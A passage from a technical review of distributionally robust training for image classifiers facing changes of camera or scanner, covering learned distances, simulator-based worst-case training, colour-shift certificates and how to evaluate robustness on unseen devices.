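The method's mean squared error in forecasting the carbon emissions of electricity grids averaged 0.0163 across 14 test sets, compared with 0.0450 for ordinary training and 0.0342 for a Wasserstein method. Its only test on images was very small. Wen and Yang trained a network with eight hidden units on 4,096 MNIST digits, reduced to 14 × 14 pixels, and tested it on MNIST and on USPS, a collection of digits from US mail. They also tested it on versions of both datasets with Gaussian noise, smooth noise and missing patches.

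| Method | Unmodified MNIST | Unmodified USPS | Average of all 8 test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.6 | 60.2 | 62.0 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 85.7 | 65.5 | 67.1 |
| Wasserstein ball in the VAE's compressed space | 82.7 | 64.1 | 68.3 |
| Generative set | 85.3 | 71.8 | 71.5 |

The gain of more than six points over Wasserstein DRO on USPS is encouraging, though the shift includes different writers as well as a different scanner. In this experiment, J was the average squared pixel error between each training image and its reconstruction, so the budget still measured pixel distance. The set differed from an ordinary Wasserstein ball because one decoder, working from eight numbers per image, had to produce all the changes, which makes the adversary somewhat more like a sensor.

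Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use a model's past errors to reshape the set. Their method works on forecasts of a single number, such as the length of a power cut. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that a power cut will last under two hours, but half of all such power cuts do. The method then moves the model's median to two hours and corrects the other quantiles in the same way. Call this correction T. Applying T to every distribution in the ambiguity set moves the centre and also replaces the cost c(y, y′) with

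c(T⁻¹(y), T⁻¹(y′)).

If T doubles all distances in some range, moving an outcome across that range counts as half as far as before, so the ambiguity set extends further there.

In simulations and on power-cut records from Indianapolis, this generally led to better decisions than an ordinary Wasserstein ball around the same model or around one refitted to the newer data. The largest improvements came when the model had the wrong shape in a way that more data could not fix. Passing a whole ambiguity set through one correction would suit a known change of scanner. But Zhou and colleagues leave multidimensional outcomes to future work, and the correction depends on observed outcomes, which a hospital does not have for a scanner it has not yet bought.

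### Missing the direction that matters

All these methods direct protection towards some changes and away from others. Rajput, in a preprint with a single author, works out what happens when the choice is wrong. Let Δ be the change that deployment makes to an input while its label stays the same, and define

Σ_task = E[ΔΔᵀ].

This matrix records how far deployment moves inputs in each direction. A brightness offset moves inputs along a single direction, while independent noise of the same average length spreads the movement evenly over all 150,528 directions of a 224 × 224 colour image.

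Training adds the penalty λE[Tr(JᵀJΣ′)], where λ is the weight, J is now the matrix of derivatives of the network's features with respect to its input, and Σ′ determines which directions are penalised. Σ′ plays the same role as M⁻¹ does in the Mahalanobis penalty.

Rajput proves the main result for a linear model. Ordinary training would give it a sensitivity v, and the penalised problem is to minimise

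½‖w − v‖² + λwᵀΣ′w, which gives w = (I + 2λΣ′)⁻¹v.

The drift is the average squared change in the output at deployment, wᵀΣ_task w. In this example, v = (0.8, 0.6), λ = 2, and the deployment shift has variance 1 along the first axis and none along the second. Each penalty matrix in the table is diagonal, with entries that add up to 1.

| Penalty | Diagonal of Σ′ | Sensitivity after training | Drift |
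|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.64 |
| Matched to the shift | (1, 0) | (0.16, 0.6) | 0.026 |
| Even | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.27, 0.2) | 0.071 |
| Wrong axis | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.12) | 0.64 |

The matched penalty divides the first sensitivity by 1 + 2 × 2 × 1 = 5 and the drift by 25. The wrong penalty leaves the drift at 0.64 because it reduces only the sensitivity to a direction that does not shift in deployment. Increasing λ to 2,000 would not help, because the first entry of Σ′ is zero and the penalty therefore has no effect on the first axis.

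In general, as λ grows, the drift approaches

‖Σ_task^(1/2) Πv‖²,

where Π keeps only the part of v that lies in directions Σ′ does not penalise. The limit is zero for every v in the span of the deployment directions exactly when Σ′ penalises all of those directions. This is the coverage condition for a penalty.

An even penalty always meets the condition, and Rajput recommends it as the default when the deployment directions are unknown. Once every relevant direction has some penalty, the choice of Σ′ changes the drift at large weights only by a constant factor. That factor is 4 in the table's example but can be much larger for images. If the deployment shift is a single brightness direction and the entries of Σ′ add up to 1, an even penalty gives each of the 150,528 directions a share of 0.0000066. At λ = 2, this reduces the drift by less than 0.01%. Giving every direction a share of 0.5,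 as in the table, would reduce the drift by 89%, but would also cut the sensitivity to every useful feature to a third.

The proof also assumes that Δ does not depend on the image. This holds for an offset but not for blur or for halving the exposure, which subtracts more from bright areas than from dark ones.

### Deep networks and the penalty

Rajput tested the idea on deep networks, where the theorem does not apply. In the cleanest experiments, the shift was strong noise in 16 known directions. The table shows accuracy on the shifted images, averaged over five runs.

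| Experiment | No penalty | Even | Matched | Wrong directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, small network, hard projection | 39.9 | 65.5 | 75.8 | 44.1 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18, hard projection | 24.2 | 35.8 | 74.1 | 26.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small network, trainable penalty | 44.0 | 61.6 | 64.6 | 61.8 |

Matching makes a large difference with hard projection, which forces the network to ignore the chosen directions completely. With the penalty people would actually use in training, penalising the wrong directions did about as well as penalising all of them, and the matched version's lead of about three points is within the variation between runs. The linear theory predicts no improvement from penalising the wrong directions, so something else in the training must have helped.

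Matching lowered a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy on Office-31 from 67.2% to 64.5%. This is one of the more relevant tests because it trains on product pictures from Amazon and tests on photographs from a digital SLR camera. Rajput attributes the lower accuracy to a weak eigengap. To pick the main directions of a shift, one ranks them by variance and looks for a sharp drop. For example, variances of 9, 8, 1 and 0.9 suggest keeping two directions. On Office-31, the last direction kept and the first one dropped had almost equal variances, so it was unclear which directions to protect.

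Matched directions also had little or no advantage over wrong ones in other tests. In estimating depth from indoor photographs in the NYU Depth dataset under changes of lighting and colour, the relative error was 0.242 without a penalty, 0.215 with matched directions and 0.211 with wrong ones. All the penalised networks also trained on the same simulated changes of lighting and colour, which probably accounts for most of the improvement. On ImageNet, matched directions were only 0.45 points better than wrong ones in one test and 0.3 points worse in another. In a speech test with the Whisper model, the word error rate was 14.6% with matched directions, 14.0% with wrong ones and 13.9% in a second run without any penalty.

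That speech result also weakens the broader claim that some penalty beat the unpenalised baseline on all fifteen main measures. The baseline in that comparison had an error rate of 23.3%, so repeating the unpenalised training lowered the error by more than the penalty did. The type of penalty also varied from task to task.

The evidence for the even penalty is slightly stronger. In a test on 100 ImageNet classes, it raised accuracy on images with moderately severe common corruptions from 82.9% to 87.2%, though the penalised network trained for 20% longer. On chest X-rays, accuracy under the worst of several shifts rose from 62.5% to 69.2% with the penalty, but the same training without it reached 66.9%. Virtual adversarial training, which perturbs each image in the direction that most changes the prediction, reached 81.7%. The X-ray figures come from a single run.

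### A distance that has never seen the new device

The main objection to learned distances is that they describe only devices that have already been measured. For example, the earlier matrix M gives uniform brightness changes almost no distance and has a limit of 0.4 on each image. If a new camera adds 0.1 to the red channel only, the image moves by 22.4 in plain pixel distance, which is within the old limit of 38.8. Under M, the part of the change that alters overall brightness adds almost nothing to the distance, but the rest has a distance of 18.3, about 46 times the new limit. The learned distance therefore excludes a harmless colour change that plain pixel distance allowed.

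Features have a related weakness, because the shift may alter the features themselves. In one of the synthetic shifts that Eastwood and colleagues studied, activations changed in every layer. A distance computed from such a network's features would be large for the new images because the network handles them badly. The distance can also be too small. If the features don't respond to a small lesion, removing it from the image adds nothing to the distance, and the worst case will include images that have lost the lesion but kept the old label.

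One reply is to keep a minimum level of protection in every direction, for example with M⁻¹ = S + τI, where S comes from known devices and τ is a positive constant. This guarantees coverage in Rajput's linear model, but with a finite radius it protects only against small changes in unfamiliar directions. In the example above, the distance is already no larger than the ordinary one in any direction, and the red cast still lies far outside the ball. Raising τ enough to cover it would also make the distance to images with their lesions removed small again.

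A better solution is to use more varied devices, if they are available. Cameras that differ in colour processing as well as exposure would have revealed the red direction. For feature distances, the features can come from a fixed network trained on images from many devices, so that they do not depend on the classifier's own weaknesses. A large network does not guarantee features that are stable across devices, since large pathology models trained on many slides still give different features for the same tissue on different scanners.

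Neither reply removes the need to test the distance on a device that played no part in learning it. With matched captures from several devices, the test could run as follows:

1. Learn the distance from all but one of the devices, and set the radius using only those devices.
2. Compute the distance between each scene's image on a familiar device and its image on the device left out. Record how many of these pairs lie within the radius. For an order-1 or order-2 ball, compare the mean or root mean square distance with the radius instead.
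3. Compute the same distance for changes that should be expensive, such as replacing an image with the nearest one of another class, or editing out the smallest lesion that matters.
4. Estimate how often a random device change costs less than a random class change. A value near 100% is what the remedy needs, and 50% means that the distance cannot tell them apart.
5. Repeat with each device left out in turn.

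If the distance relies on a few special directions, it also helps to measure how much of the new device's effect lies outside them. The red cast has a squared length of 502, of which 335 is perpendicular to uniform brightness, so a distance learned from brightness alone misses two thirds of the change. A result like this explains a failure in step 2 and shows which kind of device to add.

Passing the test is limited evidence, because Rajput shows that a penalty can remove the drift for any finite number of probes and still miss a direction that matters. The number of devices also limits what one can conclude. Suppose someone learns the distance from one group of scanners and then measures the average cost for each of four others. If a future scanner is like a random draw from the same population as those four, it has a one in five chance of having a higher cost than any of them. A scanner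 from a new manufacturer may not belong to that population.

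## Searching over the settings of the measurement process

If we know how a device works, we can build the ambiguity set directly from images the device could produce, without choosing a distance. Let G(x, φ) be a simulator that takes a training image x and returns the image the device would have stored under settings φ. Training then requires only a range Φ for the settings, such as exposures from a quarter of normal to twice normal and blur widths from zero to two pixels. The brightness offset of 0.1, which required a radius of 38.8 in pixel space, becomes one value of a single setting, and no value of that setting removes a lesion from the image.

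### Averages and worst cases over the settings

One can train on such a range in three ways:

| Objective | Quantity to minimise | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Average | E_(x,y) E_(φ∼p)[ℓ(θ; G(x, φ), y)] | Many devices or settings, in known proportions |
| Worst case per image | E_(x,y)[max_(φ∈Φ) ℓ(θ; G(x, φ), y)] | Settings that change between images and may be worst where the network is weakest |
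| Shared worst case | max_(φ∈Φ) E_(x,y)[ℓ(θ; G(x, φ), y)] | One device with fixed but unknown settings |

The average is ordinary data augmentation with random settings drawn from p, and suits an app that receives photographs from thousands of phones. The per-image worst case is a cautious model of automatic focus or exposure. The shared worst case most closely matches a change of device, because a new scanner applies the same lamp, lens and colour processing to every slide.

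The per-image and shared worst cases can favour different networks. Suppose one network misclassifies 8 of 100 images at normal exposure and 8 others when the images are dark, while a second network misclassifies the same 9 images at both exposures. The second network has the lower per-image worst-case error (9% against 16%), but the first has the lower shared worst-case error (8% against 9%).

Some settings vary even on a single device. The shared objective can allow for this by choosing a distribution π of settings instead of one value:

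min_θ max_(π∈Π) E_(φ∼π) E_(x,y)[ℓ(θ; G(x, φ), y)].

If Π contains every distribution over Φ, the worst distribution puts all its weight on the worst single setting, so searching over Π is equivalent to searching over single settings. A narrower Π can describe, for example, a scanner whose focus error follows a normal distribution of unknown width.

The shared worst case is also a form of group DRO, with one group per setting. The simulator can produce every training image under every setting, so no group is as small as the 56 images of waterbirds on land in Sagawa and colleagues' data.

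### Choosing between the average and the worst case

Suppose classifier A errs on 3% of normal images and 20% of dark ones, while B errs on 6% and 9%. If a fraction q of the images in deployment are dark, their error rates are

A: 3% + 17% × q

B: 6% + 3% × q.

These are equal at q = 3/14, or about 21%. A is better on average when q is below that share, and B is better when q is above it. B always has the better worst case, at 9% compared with 20% for A.

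The same threshold applies to a hospital that is buying one scanner and thinks there is a chance q that all its images will be dark. With q = 10%, A has an expected error of 4.7% and B of 6.3%, so A is better on average. But A's actual error rate will be either 3% or 20%, and the hospital may not notice which, because the new images arrive without verified labels. Choosing B raises the error rate by 3 points if the scanner is normal and lowers it by 11 if it is dark. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse a 20% error rate is for patients than a 9% one, which the error rates don't measure.

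An intermediate option is to take the worst case over a smaller set of distributions. If records from similar sites show that dark images never exceed 15%, the worst case is 5.55% for A and 6.45% for B, so A does better. Duan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, recommend reporting average and worst-case results together. Their example is a model of customer behaviour, but the advice suits this choice because either result alone would hide the disagreement between them.

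### The training loop

All three objectives fit into one loop:

1. Draw a batch of labelled training images.
2. Pick candidate settings from Φ and simulate the images under each of them.
3. For the average, keep the simulated images from random settings. For the per-image worst case, keep the version of each image with the highest loss. For the shared worst case, keep the setting with the highest average loss over the batch.
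4. Take a gradient step on the network's loss for the images kept, usually adding λ times its loss on the originals.

A grid search is the most thorough option in step 2, but it is practical only for a few settings. With five values per setting, three settings give 125 combinations and six give 15,625.

Random trials work with any simulator, including one that rounds or compresses, but they can miss small harmful regions. If 5% of the range is harmful, ten draws miss it 60% of the time, and a 95% chance of hitting it at least once requires 59 draws.

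Gradient ascent on φ works better when there are many settings, but it needs a simulator whose every step is differentiable, like the processing pipeline of Oala and colleagues. The gradient is zero almost everywhere for rounding and zero at any saturated pixel, so the programmer has to replace such steps with smooth approximations. The search can also stop at a local maximum, so it helps to start from several values of φ.

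Gradient steps take much more computation than the same number of random trials. If a backward pass through the network takes twice as long as a forward pass, and the simulator's time is ignored, an ordinary update takes as long as three forward passes per image. Trying ten random settings for each image adds ten forward passes, so the update takes 4.3 times as long. Ten gradient steps add the equivalent of 30 forward passes, so the update takes 11 times as long.

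Finding the shared worst case can take much less compute, because the worst setting changes slowly during training. Testing 20 settings on 500 images takes 10,000 forward passes. Doing this once every 1,000 updates, with batches of 64 images, adds about 5% to the compute needed for training. Using 500 images also gives a steadier estimate of each setting's loss than using a single batch.

### Learning the simulator from images

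Some changes, such as the combined effect of a new stain and an undocumented colour correction, have no known formula. Two studies from 2020 used simulators learned from examples instead.

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, needed only two collections of unlabelled, unpaired images, one with the change and one without. They used an existing image-translation network that separates an image's content from its style. The network learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones with the change. Its style code, a list of eight numbers in most of their experiments, serves as φ.

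One experiment used simulators learned from photographs of street signs at severity levels 0 and 2 out of 5. A classifier was trained on labelled images at level 0 only, using the worst of ten random simulator settings at each update. It scored 89.4% on signs with faded colours at level 5. Ordinary training scored 78.8%, despite also using labelled images from level 2, and adversarial training on the same labelled images from both levels scored 64.9%. The simulator therefore helped at a higher severity than those it had learned from.

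A learned simulator can also be used on a new dataset. Using a simulator that had learned to darken traffic signs in one collection raised accuracy on dark signs in another from 47.6% to 73.0%. This would matter to a hospital that has rescans of one kind of tissue and wants to classify another.

Their ImageNet results need more caution. Simulators learned on ten classes raised accuracy on 50 other classes from 26.9% to 53.0% under brightness changes and from 41.1% to 50.0% under contrast changes. But AugMix, the competing augmentation method, scored below 1% on both. Random guessing among 50 classes would score 2%, so something probably went wrong with that baseline.

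Unpaired collections pose a further risk if the images from the new scanner contain more tumours than those from the old one. A network that learns to imitate the new images can do so partly by adding tumours to training images that are still labelled "healthy".

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, avoided this problem by using pairs of the same scene with and without the change. Their simulator is a conditional variational autoencoder. An encoder sees both images of a pair and compresses the difference into a short code z, and a decoder rebuilds the changed image from the original and z. After training, the set of possible images for x is

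S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε},

where g is the decoder and z is measured relative to a centre and scale that the network predicts from x. They prove that if such a network trains well enough, this set contains a close approximation of the real changed image. Random codes then also produce images near the real one on average, which is what augmentation needs.

They tried the method on CIFAR-10 with 12 of the common corruptions at their highest severity. They also tried it on a thousand indoor scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions, where the task was to label the material at each pixel. Lighting is more a property of the scene than of the camera, but the method would work in the same way with matched scans. The table shows accuracy, and "worst case" means the most harmful code within the largest radius they tested.

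| Training images | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-10, 3 unfamiliar corruptions | CIFAR-10, worst case | Materials, real lighting | Materials, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images or one fixed light | 67.0 | 68.1 | 10.1 | 37.2 | 14.9 |
| Real changed images | 87.7 | 85.0 | 17.8 | 45.2 | 27.1 |
| Simulated, random codes | 90.5 | 89.6 | 43.4 | 41.5 | 24.7 |
| Simulated, worst codes | 90.3 | 89.9 | 55.6 | 41.7 | 35.4 |

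### Does searching for the worst case beat plain augmentation?

In Wong and Kolter's experiments, training on the worst code instead of a random one changed accuracy on actual corruptions and actual lighting by 0.3 points or less in all three comparisons. The search added about 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 on materials when the test also searched for the worst code. That test used the same simulator as the training, so it shows that the optimisation worked but is weak evidence of accuracy on a new device.

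Robey and colleagues compared three methods: plain augmentation, which trains on several random settings per image; keeping the worst of several random draws; and gradient search. Across the 16 tests of all three, accuracy averaged 74.1% for plain augmentation, 74.4% for the worst random draw and 71.3% for gradient search. The worst random draw beat plain augmentation in eight tests, lost in seven and tied in one. Gradient search was the least predictable: when brightness changed, it scored 64.8% against plain augmentation's 48.3% on one set of traffic signs, but 52.2% against 69.5% on house numbers.

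The tie may be partly due to how the printed algorithm searches. Each trial draws a separate setting for every image in the batch, and the loop keeps the trial with the highest total loss. This is a weak search that finds neither the per-image nor the shared worst case. If each image's loss varies across settings with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the other images, picking the worst of ten draws for each image would raise the average loss by about 1.54. Picking the worst of ten trials for a batch of 64 raises it by only 1.54/√64 ≈ 0.19, so the network trains on settings that are close to random. Plain augmentation also used several simulated images for every one that the search kept, so it had more data per update.

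Rusak and colleagues' noise generator comes closest to a shared worst case because it learned one noise distribution for all images. Well-tuned Gaussian noise did just as well on corruptions other than noise.

None of these comparisons settles whether a worst-case search works better than random settings. They all date from 2020, and each test set has its own fixed mix of conditions, which suits training on the average over random settings. A worst-case method should do better on the lowest score across several devices, but these experiments mostly report one score per shift. On this evidence, random settings are the sensible default, and a worst-case search is worth the extra computation only if it improves results on images from real devices.

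### A certificate for changes of colour

The certificate of Sinha and colleagues required a smooth network and held only for small pixel distances. *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2023) gives a guarantee for any network by measuring shifts as changes in settings instead of pixels. Here θ is the change in settings, not the network's weights. In the paper's colour shift, θ = (θ_R, θ_G, θ_B) multiplies the three channels by 2^θ_R, 2^θ_G and 2^θ_B and then rescales the image so that its brightest value is 1. The distance between two images is the length of the shortest θ that turns one into the other, or infinite if no θ does. Both (1, 0, 0) and (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) double the red channel relative to the other two, because the rescaling cancels any change common to all three. The second is the shortest such θ, so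 doubling the red channel moves an image a distance of √(2/3) ≈ 0.82, however many pixels change.

The smoothing step applies a random colour shift to each image before classifying it, with each component drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Take an image and its copy from a camera that shifts colours by θ. The network sees a random version of each, and the two random versions have overlapping distributions. Whatever the network does, its chance of being right can differ between the two only where the distributions do not overlap, which for normal noise is a share of at most

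ψ(‖θ‖) = erf(‖θ‖ / (2√2σ)),

where erf is the error function. This curve flattens as the distance grows, so if the shift differs from image to image, the average drop is no larger than the drop at the average distance. For every distribution within an order-1 Wasserstein distance ε of the original, it follows that

accuracy after the shift ≥ accuracy before the shift − erf(ε / (2√2σ)).

Both accuracies refer to the randomised classifier. Estimating the first one took about 25 seconds with 100,000 random samples, at 99.9% confidence.

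The size of the certified shift depends entirely on σ. For an accuracy loss of at most ten points, the certified average shift is about a quarter of σ. If a new camera doubles the red channel, accuracy can fall by up to 39 points with σ = 0.8, 16 points with σ = 2 and 3 points with σ = 10.

A large σ makes the guarantee strong by discarding colour. With σ = 10, which Kumar and colleagues used in one of their main comparisons, the largest of the three exponents exceeds the next by 8.5 on average, a factor of about 350, so the network mostly receives images with a single channel. In the limiting version, they pick one channel at random, rescale it and set the others to zero. Colour shifts then have no effect on the network's input, so its certified accuracy of 87.1% on CIFAR-10 holds for a colour shift of any size. A similar method for hue, which rotates the hue by a random angle, reaches 87.9%.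 Ordinary networks score about 93% to 95% on unshifted CIFAR-10 images, so the guarantee lowers accuracy by several points if the camera never changes.

For small shifts, the certified accuracy was fairly close to the measured accuracy of a network trained with random colour shifts but tested without randomising its input. It often exceeded the accuracy of an ordinary network. Those measured accuracies come from random shifts, and a search for the worst shift could lower them further, as Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2022) point out in an earlier version, *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*.

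The guarantee covers only images that the colour formula can produce exactly. A camera that doubles the red channel and adds a little noise is at an infinite distance, so it lies outside every ball. The proof also requires that shifting by θ₁ and then by θ₂ equals shifting by θ₁ + θ₂, and clipping or compression would break this rule. Dividing each channel by its own maximum is a simpler way to get the same protection, since it cancels this colour shift completely and keeps all three channels.

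### When the simulator is wrong

A guarantee over settings depends on how closely the simulator matches the real device. Suppose that every real image lies within a distance η of the simulated image at the device's true settings, and that changing an image raises the loss by at most Λ per unit of distance. Then the loss on the real device exceeds the shared worst case by at most Λη.

This bound is rarely reassuring. Wong and Kolter report an average error of 0.005 between a corrupted CIFAR-10 image and the closest one their simulator could produce. If this is the mean squared error per pixel value, it corresponds to a Euclidean distance of √(0.005 × 3,072) ≈ 3.9, nearly eight times the limit of 0.5 at which an attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 0.2%. The actual harm is much smaller because simulator errors are not chosen to exploit the network's weak points. In the lighting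 experiment, training on simulated light scored 3.5 to 3.7 points lower than training on real light, but on the corruptions, training on simulated images did better than training on real ones.

Training can also make the network less sensitive to small pixel changes to guard against small simulator errors. DRO-Augment similarly adds a gradient penalty to AugMix.

Most simulators also start from a stored image, which has already passed through one device. They can add blur and noise but cannot reliably remove them. For example, an extra blur of width √(1.5² − 1²) ≈ 1.12 widens a blur of width 1 to 1.5, but no further blur can narrow it back to 1. Collecting the training images on the sharpest and least noisy device available therefore helps, as does keeping the raw sensor data so that the simulator can redo the processing.

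A missing stage is worse than an inaccurate one, because no choice of φ can make up for it. For example, a simulator with noise but no compression would have missed the large drop in accuracy that Ford and colleagues found on compressed noisy images, whatever its noise level. Matched scans can reveal a missing stage. One can fit a single φ to all the pairs by minimising the average of ‖G(x, φ) − x′‖², where x′ is the scan from the other device, and then inspect the remaining differences. 8 × 8 blocks suggest that the simulator lacks compression, and stripes along the rows suggest that it lacks an effect of the sensor's electronics. This checks for missing stages only on the devices in the pairs.

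Limits that are too wide cause a different failure. If Φ includes exposures so short that every image is black, the shared worst-case loss for ten equally common classes can't fall below 2.30, the loss from giving every class equal probability. Once the network reaches that loss on black images, improving settings where the loss is already lower doesn't reduce the training objective. The per-image worst case has this problem even within narrower limits, because it evaluates each image at the exposure that hides its lesion.

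Besides narrowing the range, one can subtract from each setting's loss the lowest loss that any network could reach there:

min_θ max_(φ∈Φ) {R_φ(θ) − R*_φ},

where R_φ is the average loss at setting φ and R*_φ is that lowest loss, estimated by training a network for the setting alone. Black images then contribute 2.30 − 2.30 = 0. A moderately dark setting with a loss of 0.6 and an achievable loss of 0.2 contributes 0.4, so training works on that one. The price is an extra network for each of a handful of settings.

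Settings can also interact. A classifier might misclassify 3% of normal images, 9% of dark ones, 8% of blurred ones and 35% of those that are both dark and blurred. Varying one setting at a time would never reveal the 35% error rate. With ten settings at five levels each, there are 720 ways to move two settings away from normal and nearly ten million combinations in all, so it is feasible to test every pair but not every combination.

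Robey and colleagues trained on pairs of changes by applying two learned simulators in sequence, without any images that contained both changes. On ImageNet pictures with both low contrast and fog, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 23.2%, a large gain but still a poor result. Their formula, G₁(G₂(x, φ), φ), uses the same code φ for both simulators, so it can produce only some of the possible combinations. The order of the simulators also matters, because a camera's lens blurs the light before the sensor adds noise, and a simulator that blurs last will smooth away noise that a real image would keep.

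Real devices do not use every combination of settings. A camera with automatic exposure raises the gain when the scene is dark, so high noise and dim scenes occur together. A worst-case search that varies light and gain independently also covers bright scenes with high gain, which such a camera would seldom record, and may select them as the worst case. Drawing whole combinations of settings from image metadata, where it exists, avoids this.

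## Testing the result and comparing it with other remedies

A simulator contains only the changes that someone thought to include, so the final test of a robust classifier needs real images from a device that was not used in its training.

### A protocol for the test

1. Split the images by device or site, and also by patient or scene. If a slide is in the training set, all its patches and rescans belong there too.
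2. Keep one device for tuning and another for the final test.
3. Report accuracy on the old device, on each new device, on average over the new devices and on the worst of them.
4. Repeat the training with several random seeds.
5. Compare the result with ERM and with strong augmentation, giving each the same starting weights and the same total compute.

Splitting the data by image lets a network score well by recognising the device. If 80% of scanner A's images show tumours and 20% of scanner B's do, a network can score 80% on a random split by telling the scanners apart, which will not help it on scanner C. A network can recognise a camera from very little of the picture. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* masked the central 95% of each photograph and trained linear classifiers on the features of pretrained networks. With features from contrastive vision-language models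 (networks that learn to match pictures with captions, such as CLIP), every classifier identified the camera's manufacturer correctly more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

With five scanners, there are 20 ways to pick one for tuning and another for testing. Five of these pairs are enough to test on each scanner once.

Average accuracy can hide the improvement that worst-case training is supposed to make. If ERM scores 93%, 91% and 71% on three new scanners and a robust network scores 87%, 86% and 82%, both average 85%, but their worst scores are 11 points apart. The worst score is also the noisiest. With 200 independent images per scanner and a true accuracy of 85% on each, every score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the lowest of five scores will be, on average, about 3 points below the true accuracy. The error is larger when the images include patches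 from the same slide, because those patches are not independent.

ERM results on Camelyon17 varied across random seeds with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. With three runs per method, a difference between two methods would have a standard error of 5.2 points, and reducing that to 2 points would take about 20 runs of each. Robust training does not remove this variation. Žliobaitė (2026) points out in *What Do Learned Models Measure?* that DRO does not distinguish between solutions with the same worst-case risk, even though their outputs can differ.

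The disagreement is useful when the new device's images have no labels. Wherever two runs give different answers, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 16% of the new images, their average error must be at least 8%. (Agreement proves nothing, since both runs can make the same mistake.)

It is much harder for robust training to outperform ERM when both get equal compute. If one robust run takes as long as eight ERM runs and the team tries five radii, the equal budget for ERM is 40 runs, which could be used for a larger network, longer training or a search over augmentation strengths. If the robust method includes augmentation, the baseline needs the same augmentation without the worst-case search.

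### Effective and relative robustness

Better classifiers usually do better on shifted images too, so a high score on a new device does not prove that a method made the network robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two with a baseline. Let acc₁ be accuracy on the ordinary test set and acc₂ accuracy on the shifted one. They fit a curve β to models trained without any robustness method, so that β(acc₁) is the shifted accuracy one would expect from a model's ordinary accuracy. *Effective robustness* is

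ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

*Relative robustness* compares a network f′, trained with a robustness method, with the network f that one would have had without it:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

They fit β as a straight line after applying the logit, log(x/(1 − x)), to both accuracies. Suppose the line for a new scanner is logit β(x) = 0.80 logit(x) − 0.49. The table applies it to three made-up networks, with accuracies in per cent and robustness in percentage points.

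| Training | Old scanner | New scanner | Expected, β | Effective | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90 | 78 | 78 | 0 | – |
| Worst-case | 80 | 70 | 65 | +5 | −8 |
| Augmentation | 89 | 80 | 76.5 | +3.5 | +2 |

Worst-case training gives the highest effective robustness but the least accurate classifier. It loses less accuracy on a new scanner than an ordinary network that was equally accurate on the old one, but the ordinary network the hospital started with would still be more accurate on both scanners. Taori and colleagues therefore call a method useful only if it has positive effective robustness and also improves accuracy on the shifted data over the starting network.

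Effective robustness also depends on a trustworthy baseline. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, explain when to expect one. They compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, in every pair, the more accurate model failed where the less accurate one succeeded on fewer than 9% of images. If a shift also leaves the probability of each pattern of right and wrong answers roughly unchanged, the accuracies must fall near a line. A large shift can break this linear trend. In one of their examples, three models with ordinary accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% score 50%, 90% and 90% on the shifted data, which puts the middle one 20 points above the line through the other two.

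A change of stain could plausibly reduce the accuracy of two equally accurate networks by different amounts, if one relies on colour and the other on shape. Anyone who wants to report effective robustness for a new scanner should therefore train ordinary networks of several sizes and check how closely their accuracies on the old and new scanners follow a line. Relative robustness is more useful in practice and can be measured with only two networks.

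### Synthetic and natural shifts in 2020

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They called a shift synthetic if it modified existing images, as common corruptions and adversarial attacks do, and natural if it used unmodified ones, as ImageNetV2 does. Robustness to synthetic shifts was only weakly related to robustness to natural ones. Among the nonstandard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness against attacks.

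ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a test set of video frames, is more favourable to adversarial training than most test sets. It scores a classifier on its worst result among about 20 neighbouring frames that look alike to people. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points. But those that used a ResNet-50 had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, so on average they made more errors than ordinary networks. On a similar test built from YouTube videos, the two averages were +4.9 and −0.7 points.

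Training on much more data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, but the gains were small. The best such model cut the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had no effective robustness.

One exception was an adversarially trained network with extra denoising layers, which had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 on ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ordinary objects. However, replacing photographs with renditions is not a measurement shift, and none of the natural test sets changed only the camera. Taori and colleagues knew of no pretrained ImageNet model that used DRO, so the closest method in their study was adversarial training, the order-∞ case of Wasserstein DRO.

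### Tests with a real camera

Researchers at Seoul National University have since built two datasets in which the camera settings do change. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, for which they showed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a monitor in a dark room and photographed them with the room lights on and off. Each of the 1,000 test pictures has 27 manual exposures per lighting condition, from three values each of ISO, shutter speed and aperture, plus five automatic ones. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) added ImageNet-ES Diverse, which consists of photographs of 1,000 printed pictures under six lighting conditions.

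The 2024 team fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with several kinds of augmentation and tested it on the original pictures, common corruptions of them (ImageNet-C) and the photographs.

| Fine-tuning | Original | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and flipping | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| The same, with simple colour changes | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| The same, with AugMix and DeepAugment | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
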